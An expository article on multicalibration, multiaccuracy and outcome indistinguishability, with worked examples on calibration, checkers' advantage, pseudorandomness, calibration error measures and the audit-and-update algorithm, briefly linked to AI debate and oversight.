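# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as honesty towards limited checkers

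## What problem are these definitions meant to solve?

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are mathematical conditions on systems that predict probabilities. Both require that no test in a limited collection can distinguish the system's probabilities from the truth. Researchers in algorithmic fairness introduced multicalibration in 2017. A group with several of the same members introduced outcome indistinguishability in 2020, drawing on ideas from cryptography. Computer scientists have since used both in learning theory, and more recently in work on how people might supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check.

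These definitions are an attempt to state what a judge who has to rely on probabilities, but can't compute the right ones, can reasonably demand. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board has the files of past patients, a record of who lived, and perhaps the program's estimates, but no independent way to work out the correct probability for a patient. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar example, in which a person trains an AI system to write software but the changes to the code are too complex to read and understand in full.

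### A probability that nobody sees

A *case* is anything a prediction is about, such as a patient, a loan application, a day's weather, or an answer that might be correct. Each case i has an *outcome*, which is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it does not. *Nature* is the conventional name for the process that produces the outcomes, and p*(i) is the probability that this process gives case i the outcome 1. A *predictor* is a function that gives each case i an estimate of p*(i), written p(i), between 0 and 1. Nature need not be random, since every p*(i) could be 0 or 1, with the outcomes following from laws too complicated for anyone to work out.

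The judge cannot enforce the obvious requirement, that p equal p*, because only outcomes can be observed. Tossing a bent coin a thousand times gives a good estimate of its probability of heads, but a patient lives through the next five years only once. If the predictor sees only a few coarse facts about each patient, we can pool similar patients and take the probability for each type to be the fraction of that type who survive. Dwork and colleagues point out that this interpretation fails once the data include a genome or a browsing history, because then no two cases are of the same type.

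Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates the difficulty with an example. A life insurer wants to know Sam's risk of dying in the next twelve months. The insurer could compare Sam with people of the same age and sex, or also take smoking, diet and exercise into account. Each choice gives a different number, and Dawid sees no good reason to expect the numbers to approach a fixed value as the description grows more detailed. Checking whether they do would also be hard, because each added detail shrinks the group of people who match Sam, until only Sam is left.

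More data on groups will not recover the individual figures either. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, discuss a risk score for violent offenders. In one of its categories, 35% of a sample of 116 people reoffended. They note that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, which nobody observes. A 35% rate could come from a population in which everybody has a 35% risk of reoffending, or from one in which 35% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. Someone who samples people at random, sees each person's outcome once and knows nothing else about them will get data with the same distribution from both populations, however large the sample.

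### Calibration and proper losses

Forecasters have long had a way around this, which is to compare predictions with outcomes and leave the "true" probabilities alone. A predictor has *calibration* if, among the cases to which it assigns probability v, a fraction v have outcome 1. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten winter days, and it rains on eight of them. Those forecasts are calibrated. (Ten days are too few for a verdict, of course. Even if the true probability were 0.8 every day and the days were independent, exactly eight wet days would turn up only about 30% of the time. The definition is really about long runs and large populations.)

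Calibration is a weak requirement, as another of Dawid's examples shows. Suppose wet and dry days strictly alternate, starting with a wet day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, because it rains on half the days. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right is also calibrated. The judge can tell them apart by checking only the odd-numbered days, when it always rains but the first forecaster still says 50%.

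Checking subsets is therefore a stronger test than checking the whole, but the judge cannot be free to pick any subset. If the judge picks out the dry days afterwards, any forecaster who gave those days a chance of rain fails. The ten-day forecast comes from Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, in which the mayor of the rainy city makes this kind of complaint. In a second city, the forecast was 20% each day and it rained on two of the ten days. The mayor asks why the forecaster was so much more pessimistic about the rainy city's sunny days, when they were just as sunny as the second city's. The reply is that nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. When an auditor finds a group that did better than predicted, either the learning algorithm missed something it could have learned or the group was lucky. Hébert-Johnson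 and colleagues propose to judge the predictor on every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data, and on no others, and multicalibration is the precise version of this proposal.

The other traditional tool is a penalty on each prediction. A *proper loss* is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. Squared error is an example. If the true probability is q and the report is v, the expected penalty is

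q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v²
= (v − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on v, and the first is zero only at v = q. Cross-entropy, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred, has the same property. So with enough cases, a judge who knows nothing about p* can still find out which of two predictors is closer to it on average.

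The judge cannot tell how close the predictor is to the true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, stress that the judge sees only the sum of two terms, Nature's randomness and the predictor's squared distance from the true probabilities. For example, a predictor that assigns 1/2 to every case has an average squared error of 0.25 whether the outcomes are fair coin flips or were fixed from the start. If they are coin flips, the error is all Nature's randomness and the predictor is perfect. If they were fixed, the randomness is zero and the predictor is off by 1/2 on every case.

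### Checkers and their advantage

Outcome indistinguishability tests whether real outcomes can be told apart from artificial ones generated from a predictor, instead of measuring how far the predictions are from the true probabilities. The artificial outcome for case i is the result of flipping a coin that lands on 1 with probability p(i), the predictor's probability for that case. A *checker*, also called a distinguisher or an auditor, is an algorithm of limited size that receives a case with either its real outcome or an artificial one and outputs yes or no. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it outputs yes on real outcomes and on artificial ones.

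In the alternating weather example, a checker that outputs yes on wet, odd-numbered days does so on half of all days in the real record, but on only a quarter of days when outcomes are drawn from the constant 50% forecast. Its advantage is therefore 1/4. A checker that outputs yes on every wet day has no advantage, because half the days are wet in both the real and the simulated record.

The limit on the checkers' size is essential. If checkers could be arbitrary functions, the largest advantage among them would equal the average gap between p(i) and p*(i), so only p* itself would pass them all, which is the same unenforceable demand as before. With the limit, a predictor can pass while being quite different from p*.

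Cryptographers had taken the same approach to random bits decades earlier. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has 10,000, the generator can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^10,000 strings of that length. Its output is therefore far from uniformly random, and a checker with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed. But no small program outputs yes noticeably more often on a good generator's strings than on 10,000 real coin flips. Two sources are *computationally indistinguishable* when every efficient program has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

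On this view, randomness is relative to the observer. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, illustrates this with a game in which Alice flips a coin and Bob has to guess the result while it is still in the air. The coin's motion already determines how it will land, yet Bob is right only half the time. Instruments that record the motion precisely don't help if Bob cannot process the readings before the coin lands, but he may do much better if they are connected to a powerful enough computer. Goldreich also warns that a generator that has passed some ad hoc collection of statistical tests may well fail the next one. The same applies to predictors, so what we can conclude from a pass depends on the class of tests used.

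### The hidden halves

Dwork and colleagues combine the two strands in a small example. The true probability p* is 1 for half the cases and 0 for the other half, so every outcome is determined. But the halves are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient observer can guess which half a case belongs to with probability noticeably better than 1/2. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to every case therefore passes every efficient test.

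To see why, suppose some efficient checker had an advantage against it. Let a be how often the checker outputs yes when it sees a case with its real outcome, and b how often it does so with the opposite outcome. A coin flip matches the real outcome half the time, so the checker outputs yes on coin-flip outcomes at the rate (a + b)/2, and its advantage is (a − b)/2. (If b is larger, reversing the checker's answers makes the advantage positive.) Anyone could turn this checker into a guesser that flips a coin for the outcome, runs the checker on the pair, keeps the coin's value if the answer is yes and switches it if the answer is no. The guess is right with probability a/2 + (1 − b)/2, which is 1/2 plus the advantage. A checker with an advantage of 0.1 would therefore yield a guesser that is right 60% of the time, and by assumption there is no such guesser.

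The constant prediction 1/2 differs from p* by 1/2 on every case, just as it did in the alternating weather example. It failed there because anybody can tell an odd day from an even one. The only difference here is how hard it is to find the dividing line. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge both that 1/2 captures the best computationally feasible understanding of Nature and that it is an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection can detect. Whether a predictor passes also depends on how the cases are described. If a new measurement reveals which half each case belongs to, the same predictor fails.

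This suggests a candidate definition of honesty for systems that report probabilities. A predictor is honest towards a class of checkers if no checker in the class has more than a small advantage against it. In the everyday sense, honest speakers assert what they believe. The candidate definition does not involve belief, and how far the two notions agree is an open question.

### How the ideas developed

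In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This certainty extends to any infinite selection of days, as long as each day is chosen using only what the forecaster knew the day before. Dawid found this troubling, since real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated and no sensible one would be so sure. He also pointed out that calibration does not need a "true" probability of rain. Later work on forecasting required predictions to be calibrated on more and more sets of days. Dwork and colleagues list examples that include prime-numbered days and days that follow exactly forty days and nights of rain.

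Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (preprint 2017, published 2018) arrived at a similar requirement from a concern about discrimination. A lender could assign everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying. Those predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would still refuse the members who were good risks. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group that a class of simple computations can pick out, which prevents this whenever the class can pick out the good risks. The 2020 paper on outcome indistinguishability then restated the requirement in cryptographic terms and showed that multicalibration is essentially one level in a hierarchy of such conditions.

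Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the idea to the theory of AI debate in 2025. In their protocol, two AI systems argue before a human who cannot check the answer directly, and one of them can always find probabilities that the other cannot distinguish from the truth. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) continues work on the definitions themselves with an efficient method for outcomes more complex than yes or no, such as the next word of a text or the rainfall in all fifty US states on a given day. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

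## What do multiaccuracy, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability require?

These three definitions differ mainly in what information their tests can use.

### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Let i be a random case, y its real outcome (0 or 1) and p(i) the prediction for it. A test is a function c that takes a case and its prediction and returns a weight between −1 and 1. A predictor satisfies multicalibration for a class of tests, with tolerance γ, if every test c in the class satisfies

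|E[c(i, p(i)) · (y − p(i))]| ≤ γ.

E is the average over cases and their real outcomes, and the bars denote absolute value. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this form, with x for the case and f for the predictor. A test that returns 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else checks whether the predictions for that group are too low or too high on average. If it returns 1 only for members whose prediction is 0.7, it checks whether their outcomes average 0.7. *Multiaccuracy* is the same requirement with weaker tests, which take the case but not the prediction, so that c(i, p(i)) becomes c(i).

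A judge can estimate these averages from past records, since they involve only predictions and outcomes. For any given case, y equals the true probability p*(i) on average, so replacing y with p*(i) doesn't change the formula's value. Each test therefore measures a weighted average of the errors p*(i) − p(i), even though nobody can observe any individual error.

Suppose half of all cases belong to group A and half to group B, and the outcome is 1 for 80% of A and 40% of B. A predictor that assigns 0.6 to everyone is calibrated, because the overall rate is 60%. But the test for membership of A gives ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10, and the test for B gives −0.10, so the predictor fails multiaccuracy for any tolerance below 0.10.

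The predictions are off by 0.2 within each group, and the tests show half of that because each group is half the population. This scaling makes the requirement very weak for small groups. If a group contains 5% of the cases, a tolerance of 0.05 permits errors of any size on that group.

We can repair the predictor by assigning 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B. Now suppose A has two equal halves with true rates of 0.7 and 0.9, and another predictor assigns 0.9 to the first half and 0.7 to the second. Its average prediction on A is still 0.8, so it is multiaccurate for A and B. It is not multicalibrated, because only 70% of the members of A with a prediction of 0.9 have outcome 1. The test that picks out these cases gives ¼ × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.05.

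The judge doesn't need to know how A is split into halves, because the predictor's output shows the split. By contrast, the predictor that assigns 0.8 to all of A passes every multicalibration test for A and B. Its output omits the real difference between the halves but doesn't show a false one. Dwork and colleagues give a more extreme example of what multiaccuracy allows. If every true probability is 1/2, a predictor that assigns 0 or 1 to each case at random is multiaccurate for any class of limited complexity, even though it rates some cases as certain and others as impossible when all have the same risk.

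### Outcome indistinguishability

Let D be a checker, and let D(i, y) be the probability that it outputs yes on case i with outcome y. (For a checker that makes no random choices, this is always 0 or 1.) Let ỹ be the artificial outcome drawn from p(i). A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a class of checkers, with tolerance ε, if every D in the class satisfies

|Pr[D outputs yes on (i, y)] − Pr[D outputs yes on (i, ỹ)]| ≤ ε.

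In the two-group example, consider the checker that outputs yes if the case is in A and the outcome is 1. It outputs yes with probability ½ × 0.8 = 0.40 on real outcomes, and with probability ½ × 0.6 = 0.30 on outcomes drawn from the predictor that assigns 0.6 to everyone. Its advantage is the difference, 0.10, which is also the result of the multiaccuracy test for A.

The two numbers agree for a general reason. On a particular case i, the checker outputs yes on the real outcome with probability

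p*(i) · D(i, 1) + (1 − p*(i)) · D(i, 0),

and on the artificial outcome with the same expression, but with p(i) in place of p*(i). Subtracting one from the other and averaging over cases gives

advantage = |E[(p*(i) − p(i)) · (D(i, 1) − D(i, 0))]|.

The last factor measures how much the checker's answer depends on the outcome. It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the case, so it is a multiaccuracy test. Every checker's advantage is therefore the result of such a test.

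The converse also holds. Given a test c, we can build a checker as follows. If c(i) is positive and the outcome is 1, it outputs yes with probability c(i). If c(i) is negative and the outcome is 0, it outputs yes with probability −c(i). Otherwise, it outputs no. For this checker, D(i, 1) − D(i, 0) equals c(i), so its advantage is the absolute value of the test's result. OI against checkers that do not receive the prediction is therefore the same condition as multiaccuracy, with ε = γ.

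If the checker also receives the prediction p(i), the same derivation works, because the prediction is the same whether the outcome is real or artificial. The last factor now depends on both the case and the prediction, which makes it a multicalibration test. So OI against checkers that receive the prediction for the sampled case is the same condition as multicalibration. For the predictor that swaps the predictions for the two halves of A, a checker can distinguish real from artificial outcomes by outputting yes when a member of A has prediction 0.7 and outcome 1, or prediction 0.9 and outcome 0. It outputs yes on 30% of real samples and 20% of artificial ones.

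Dwork and colleagues call these two access levels *no-access* and *sample-access* OI. At the next level the checker can query the predictor on other cases, and at the highest it can read the predictor's code. Ordinary calibration also fits this scheme. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pair of prediction and real outcome has the same distribution as the pair of prediction and artificial outcome. In other words, it passes every checker that receives the prediction and the outcome but not the case.

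The table shows how the example's three predictors perform when the only thing a checker can use about a case is whether it belongs to A or B.

| The checker receives | Condition | 0.6 for everyone | 0.8 in A, 0.4 in B | Halves of A the wrong way round, 0.4 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and outcome | Calibration | passes | passes | fails |
| Case and outcome | Multiaccuracy | fails | passes | passes |
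| Case, prediction and outcome | Multicalibration | fails | passes | fails |

Multicalibration is also stronger than multiaccuracy and overall calibration combined. For example, suppose a population consists of two equal-sized groups, C and D, and a predictor assigns 0.5 to half of each group and 0.7 to the other half. In C, the true rates are 0.4 for the cases predicted at 0.5 and 0.8 for those predicted at 0.7. In D, the true rate is 0.6 for both halves. The average prediction is correct in each group, and both predicted values are correct over the whole population. But the cases in C predicted at 0.5 have a true rate of 0.4, which violates multicalibration.

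### Translating between groups and checkers

The translation is exact when γ limits the weighted average. Fairness researchers usually want a guarantee about the members of each group, however small. The original definition, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, therefore requires that among the members of a group who receive a given prediction v, the average true probability lie within α of v. If the predictor uses k different values on the group, the definition exempts any value that fewer than a fraction α/k of the members receive, so the exemptions cover at most a fraction α of the group. Dwork and colleagues explain that without this exemption nobody could learn such a predictor from a small data set.

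The error should be measured relative to the size of the slice, because otherwise a predictor can pass with large errors spread over many small slices. Suppose every true probability is 1/2 and a predictor gives each case one of the hundred values 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995 at random. Each value goes to 1% of the cases, so a test that singles out one value gives a weighted average error of less than 0.005. The predictor passes all such tests with a tolerance of 0.01, even though its predictions are off by 0.25 on average. The weighted-average form detects this only if the class includes tests that combine many values, such as one that returns 1 for predictions below 1/2 and −1 for predictions above 1/2, which gives 0.25.

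Translating OI into a guarantee about groups loses some accuracy. To get multiaccuracy from OI, Dwork and colleagues assign to each group S the checker that outputs yes when the case is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the error on S multiplied by the share of cases in S. If the smallest group has share s, OI with ε = α · s guarantees an error of at most α on every group. For example, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 on a group that makes up 1% of the population requires an advantage of at most 0.0005.

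A checker that makes no random choices can be translated into two groups. One contains the cases on which it outputs yes if the outcome is 1, and the other contains the cases on which it outputs yes if the outcome is 0. The checker's advantage is at most the sum of the errors on these two groups, so multiaccuracy with α = ε/2 is enough to keep the advantage within ε. Deciding whether a case belongs to a given group takes at most one run of the checker, so simple checkers give simple groups.

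For multicalibration, the proof first rounds the predictions to a grid with spacing of about 1/m. It then uses one checker for each combination of group and grid value, which outputs yes if the case is in the group, has that prediction and has outcome 1. Every slice that the definition does not exempt has a share of at least α · s/m, so an error of α on it gives an advantage of at least α² · s/m. OI has to hold with a tolerance of α² · s/m, which is 0.0001 for α = 0.1, s = 0.1 and m = 10.

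The other direction, from multicalibration to OI, requires a much smaller change in tolerance. Each checker yields two groups for every grid value. The slices that the definition covers contribute at most 2α to the checker's advantage, and the exempt slices contribute at most another 2α because they contain so few cases. Multicalibration with α = ε/4 is therefore enough for OI with tolerance ε.

These checkers all examine one case at a time, but an auditor usually has many records. Dwork and colleagues use a standard argument from cryptography to bound how much the extra records help. They replace n real outcomes with artificial ones, one at a time. If a checker distinguishes the all-real file from the all-artificial one with advantage ε, at least one replacement must change its rate of yes answers by at least ε/n. Filling in the other n − 1 records in advance gives a single-case checker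 with at least that advantage. So if no single-case checker has an advantage above ε/n, no n-case checker has one above ε, provided that the class is rich enough to include checkers with records filled in this way. For a file of 1,000 patients, the single-case tolerance has to be 1,000 times stricter than the tolerance for the whole file.

### Why passing does not mean being close to p*

A predictor can satisfy OI and still make large errors. A checker's advantage is small whenever the errors p*(i) − p(i) are uncorrelated with the checker's weights, and large errors can be uncorrelated with the weights of every checker in a limited class. In the example of the hidden halves, every error is +1/2 or −1/2, but no efficient computation can predict the sign. In the two-group example, every checker that uses only the groups has zero advantage against the predictor that assigns 0.8 to all of A,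 although that predictor is off by 0.1 on every member of A. Conversely, a predictor that is close to p* on average does satisfy OI, because no checker's advantage can exceed the average distance between p and p*.

A stronger requirement, which Dwork and colleagues call *prediction indistinguishability*, is that no checker can distinguish the predictions from the true probabilities. The checker receives a case, its real outcome and a number q, which is either p*(i) or p(i). The outcome is always real and only the probability varies, whereas OI keeps the prediction fixed and varies the outcome. The definition makes mathematical sense, although nobody could run such a check in practice.

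This requirement is far too strong, because a single trivial checker can force p to be close to p*. Using one subtraction and one coin toss, the checker outputs no with probability |y − q| and yes otherwise. Suppose every true probability is 0 or 1, so that the outcome y always equals p*(i). The checker then always outputs yes when q is the true probability, and outputs no with probability |p*(i) − p(i)| when q is the prediction. Its advantage is exactly the average distance between p and p*, which is 1/2 for the hidden halves and the constant prediction 1/2.

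If the true probabilities are a completely random pattern of zeros and ones, a learner can pass only by seeing the outcomes of nearly all cases in advance. If the pattern is pseudorandom, a short program generates it, but no efficient predictor can pass.

Many tests from the older literature on forecasting are an important exception. They accept truthful records, meaning those whose outcomes really came from the stated probabilities, at about the same rate whatever the probabilities were. A test of calibration on a long record is an example. Dwork and colleagues prove that OI and prediction indistinguishability are equivalent for these tests, up to a factor of three in the tolerance. Artificial outcomes together with the predictions that generated them form a truthful record, and so do real outcomes together with p*. These tests accept both records at nearly the same rate, so comparing the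 predictor's record with either one gives nearly the same result. The subtraction checker is not such a test, because it always accepts a truthful record of certainties but accepts a truthful record of fair coin flips only half the time.

### Outcomes with more than two values

A single probability cannot describe an outcome such as the length of a hospital stay or the next word of a text. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the predictor with a model that gives each case a full probability distribution over outcomes. The checker receives the case, the predicted distribution and an outcome, and tries to tell whether the outcome is real or was drawn from that distribution. *Generative OI* requires that the checker cannot reliably do this. Some model can always satisfy the condition in principle, because Nature's distributions do. The number of samples that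 the paper's learning algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, but its running time grows in proportion to the number itself. Doubling the length of a text squares the number of possible texts, so longer texts require only modestly more data but soon make the computation impractical.

A less demanding option is to assume a standard shape, such as a bell curve, and predict only its mean and variance. This fails if Nature's outcomes have a different shape, because some simple checker will detect the difference whatever the predicted mean and variance are.

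A predictor can instead give only a summary, such as the mean, and make no claim about the rest of the distribution. Artificial outcomes can then be generated in more than one way, so the definition has to specify which ways are allowed. Dwork and colleagues show that the choice matters. Suppose the real outcome is never above 1/2 and is at most 1/4 half of the time. Its mean is then at most 3/8, so a prediction of 1/2 is false. One checker outputs yes when the outcome is at most 1/2. Artificial outcomes that always equal 1/2 have the predicted mean and fool it. Another checker outputs yes when the outcome is at most 1/4. Artificial outcomes that are 0 or 1 with equal probability also have the predicted mean and fool this one. No distribution with mean 1/2 fools both. A false summary can therefore pass any number of separate audits if the artificial outcomes may change from one audit to the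 next. The stricter version, *existential OI*, requires one model that agrees with the predicted summaries and fools all the checkers at once.

The link with multicalibration holds only for some summaries. It holds for the mean because the average of the individual means in a group equals the mean of the group's pooled outcomes, which anyone can estimate. Variance lacks this property. If half of a group always has outcome 0 and the other half always has outcome 1, every individual variance is zero, but the variance of the pooled outcomes is 1/4. Dwork and colleagues prove that when the checkers ignore the predicted mean, a predictor can report a variance of zero for everyone and still satisfy existential OI. The remedy, from earlier work by Jung and co-authors, is to compare only cases with the same mean, because their individual variances do average to the pooled variance.

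### What counts as approximately calibrated?

No trained predictor is perfectly calibrated, and how we measure the remaining error matters. The most common measure, *expected calibration error*, takes the gap between each predicted value and the actual rate among the cases with that value, then averages these gaps over all cases. Gopalan and Hu show that this error equals the largest advantage of any checker that receives only the prediction and the outcome.

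They also show that the calibration error can jump when the predictions change only slightly. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to both has an error of zero. If it instead assigns 0.499 to the first and 0.501 to the second, its error is 0.499, because the outcome is always 0 when it predicts 0.499 and always 1 when it predicts 0.501. Whether this is a fault of the measure depends on who reads the predictions. Someone who rounds them to two digits would find them calibrated, but someone who reads the third digit could predict every outcome.

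*Distance to calibration* removes the jump. It is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated, which is 0.001 in this example. But this distance depends on which other predictors are possible for the same cases, and we can't determine that from a list of predictions and outcomes. Gopalan and Hu construct two situations that produce identical lists, although the distance could be 0.1 in one and less than 0.02 in the other.

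A judge with only such a list can instead use *smooth calibration error*, which is the largest result of any test whose weight depends only on the prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. This error is about 0.0005 in the example, and it is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance to calibration that the list allows.

For multicalibration there is a further choice, about whether the test can change from one predicted value to another. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, defines the ordinary error by choosing one group and adding up the sizes of its errors over all predicted values:

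max over c of Σ_v |E[c(i) · 1{p(i) = v} · (v − y)]|.

The symbol 1{p(i) = v} is 1 for cases with prediction v and 0 for all others, and Σ_v means the sum over the values v. *Swap multicalibration* moves the maximum inside the sum, so that the judge can choose a different group for each value:

Σ_v max over c of |E[c(i) · 1{p(i) = v} · (v − y)]|.

Suppose a predictor uses only the values 0.3 and 0.7, and assigns each value to half of group A and half of group B. The prediction 0.3 is off by 0.2 for A and correct for B. The prediction 0.7 is correct for A and off by 0.2 for B. Each of these two errors affects a quarter of the cases, so it contributes 0.05. The ordinary error is 0.05, because neither group contains both errors. The swap error is 0.10, because it adds up the worst group's error for each value. With a hundred values, each wrong for a different group, the two measures could differ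 by a factor of a hundred.

Swap multicalibration, the stronger notion, matters when people act on the predictions. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (2023) proves that it is equivalent to a guarantee about losses that holds even when a critic chooses a different loss and a different rival rule for each predicted value. Okoroafor notes that rounding an ordinary multicalibrated predictor to a coarser grid makes it swap multicalibrated, with a larger error.

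The swap error is also easier to check. Given a routine that finds the worst group for any weighting of the cases, an auditor can estimate the swap error of a predictor with m values using 2m calls, because each value can be handled separately. The ordinary error uses a single group for all the values, and Okoroafor's method for estimating it needs 2^m calls, one for each combination of guesses about whether each value is too high or too low. With 20 values, the swap error takes 40 calls and the ordinary error takes about a million. A much faster method is unlikely, because closely approximating the ordinary error is NP-hard for some classes, even when finding the worst group for a given weighting is easy.

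## How is a predictor built that passes every test in a class?

Most known constructions are versions of an audit-and-update procedure. The learner finds a test that the predictor fails, corrects the predictions in the direction that the test indicates, and then looks for another failed test. The learner can reduce the predictor's worst error this way without computing it.

### Audit and update

The *bias* of a predictor p on a test c is the average b = E[c(i, p(i)) · (y − p(i))] from the definition of multicalibration. The procedure has four steps.

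1. Start with some predictor, such as the one that assigns 1/2 to every case.
2. Search the class for a test whose bias is above ε or below −ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Replace each prediction p(i) with p(i) + b · c(i, p(i)).
4. Change any prediction above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0, then return to step 2.

If the procedure stops, the predictor passes every test in the class. It is less obvious that it ever stops, because groups overlap and a correction for one can spoil the predictions for another. The proof follows the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, E[(p* − p)²]. Nobody can compute this quantity, but only the proof uses it. Step 3 lowers it by

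E[(p* − p)²] − E[(p* − p − b·c)²]
= 2b · E[c · (p* − p)] − b² · E[c²]
≥ 2b² − b² = b².

The last line follows because y averages to p*(i) on each case, so E[c · (p* − p)] equals b, and because c² is at most 1. Step 4 can't increase the squared distance, since p* lies between 0 and 1. Every update therefore lowers the squared distance by more than ε². The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² updates, or 400 for ε = 0.05. If the first predictor is the constant 1/2, the squared distance starts at no more than 1/4 and the limit is 100 updates. Dwork and colleagues take a step half as long and get a drop of at least 3ε²/4, which changes only the constant in the limit.

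In the earlier example, half of all cases belong to group A, with a true rate of 0.8, and half to group B, with a true rate of 0.4. Suppose the procedure starts by predicting 0.6 for everyone, with ε = 0.01. The bias on the test for A is ½ × 0.2 = 0.10, so the first update raises A's predictions to 0.7. This lowers the average squared distance from 0.04 to 0.025, a drop of 0.015, compared with the guaranteed 0.01. Three more updates raise A's predictions to 0.75, 0.775 and 0.7875, where the remaining bias is about 0.006. Four similar updates lower B's predictions to 0.4125, and the procedure stops after eight updates in total. If the class also contains a test that returns 1 on A and −1 on B, the bias on that test is 0.2 at the start, and a single update using it gives exactly 0.8 and 0.4.

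The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues moves the predictions by the whole estimated gap. For multicalibration it corrects one slice at a time, where a slice is the members of a group who share a prediction. The predictor that had the two halves of A the wrong way round gives 0.9 to the half whose true rate is 0.7, and 0.7 to the half whose true rate is 0.9. The algorithm first moves the members predicted at 0.9 to their true rate, 0.7. Everyone in A now has the prediction 0.7, but the rate for A is 0.8, so the algorithm moves them all to 0.8. This second update makes the predictions that the first had corrected wrong again. Even so, the average squared distance between prediction and true rate within A falls each time, from 0.04 to 0.02 and then to 0.01.

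Correcting a small slice changes few predictions, so smaller slices require more updates. If every group contains at least a fraction g of the population and the permitted error within a group is α, the number of updates grows as 1/(α²g) for multiaccuracy and 1/(α⁴g) for multicalibration. With α = g = 0.1, these are 1,000 and 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

The procedure can also start from a trained model, such as a neural network, and correct it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the corrected predictor is also calibrated on each set of cases to which the original model gave the same prediction. Then its squared distance from p* is smaller than the original's by at least the average squared change in the predictions, apart from a small error term.

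### Why the predictor stays small

The finished predictor consists of its starting point and a list of corrections. To apply a correction based on a checker D, it needs the weight D(i, 1) − D(i, 0), which takes two runs of the checker, followed by an addition and the clipping to [0, 1]. If every checker has circuit size at most s, the whole predictor has size O(s/ε²), meaning at most a constant times s/ε². For example, with checkers of 10,000 elementary steps and ε = 0.05, at most 100 corrections require 200 copies of a checker, or about two million steps plus some arithmetic. (The bound covers checkers that see at most the prediction for the sampled case. Checkers that can query the predictor elsewhere may force it to be far larger.)

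This bound does not depend on how complex nature is, because the predictor only has to include the patterns that the checkers can detect. If 100 bits describe each case, almost every rule that assigns outcomes to cases needs a circuit of more than 10^27 steps, so the small predictor will usually be wrong about many cases.

Complexity theorists knew this before anyone had defined multiaccuracy. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves that every function from bit strings to [0, 1] has an efficiently computable "simulator", meaning that every circuit of a fixed polynomial size has approximately the same correlation with the simulator as with the original function. If the original function is p* and the simulator is the predictor, this is multiaccuracy, as *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*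 (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) points out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the 2009 paper for their multiaccuracy algorithm, to which they added the slices.

The result is known as a regularity lemma, after similar results about graphs. One of these, the weak regularity lemma of Frieze and Kannan, follows from the 2008 version by Trevisan and colleagues when each case is a pair of points in a large network and its outcome is 1 if a link joins them. Each test counts the links between two sets of points. The Frieze-Kannan lemma gives a short description of the network that predicts all of these counts, with errors that are small compared with the total number of pairs. The length of the description depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the network.

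The predictor constructed above is larger than the checkers it passes, by a factor of about 1/ε². Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators* that, for any Nature with yes-or-no outcomes, some randomised circuit of polynomial size passes even checkers polynomially larger than itself, as long as the permitted advantage is a constant. Their method lets the limit on the checkers' size depend on Nature, but keeps it below a ceiling that is the same for every Nature.

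The squared-distance argument suggests why this is possible. Take a list of circuit sizes, each much larger than the one before, and for each size find the predictor closest to p* in squared distance. That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so one of roughly the first 1/(4ε²) steps along the list must reduce it by at most ε². Choose the predictor just before that step. If a checker well below the next size had an advantage above ε, one update would produce a predictor within the next size that was closer to p* by more than ε², contradicting the choice of step. In this simple version, the bound on the predictor's size is enormous when ε is small.

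### Finding a failed test is the hard part

There are at most 1/ε² updates, but each one requires a search through the class. The simplest search tries every test. If each person has 100 yes-or-no attributes, and each group is defined by particular values of four of them, there are about 63 million groups, which a computer can go through. If each group is defined by ten attributes, there are about 18 quadrillion.

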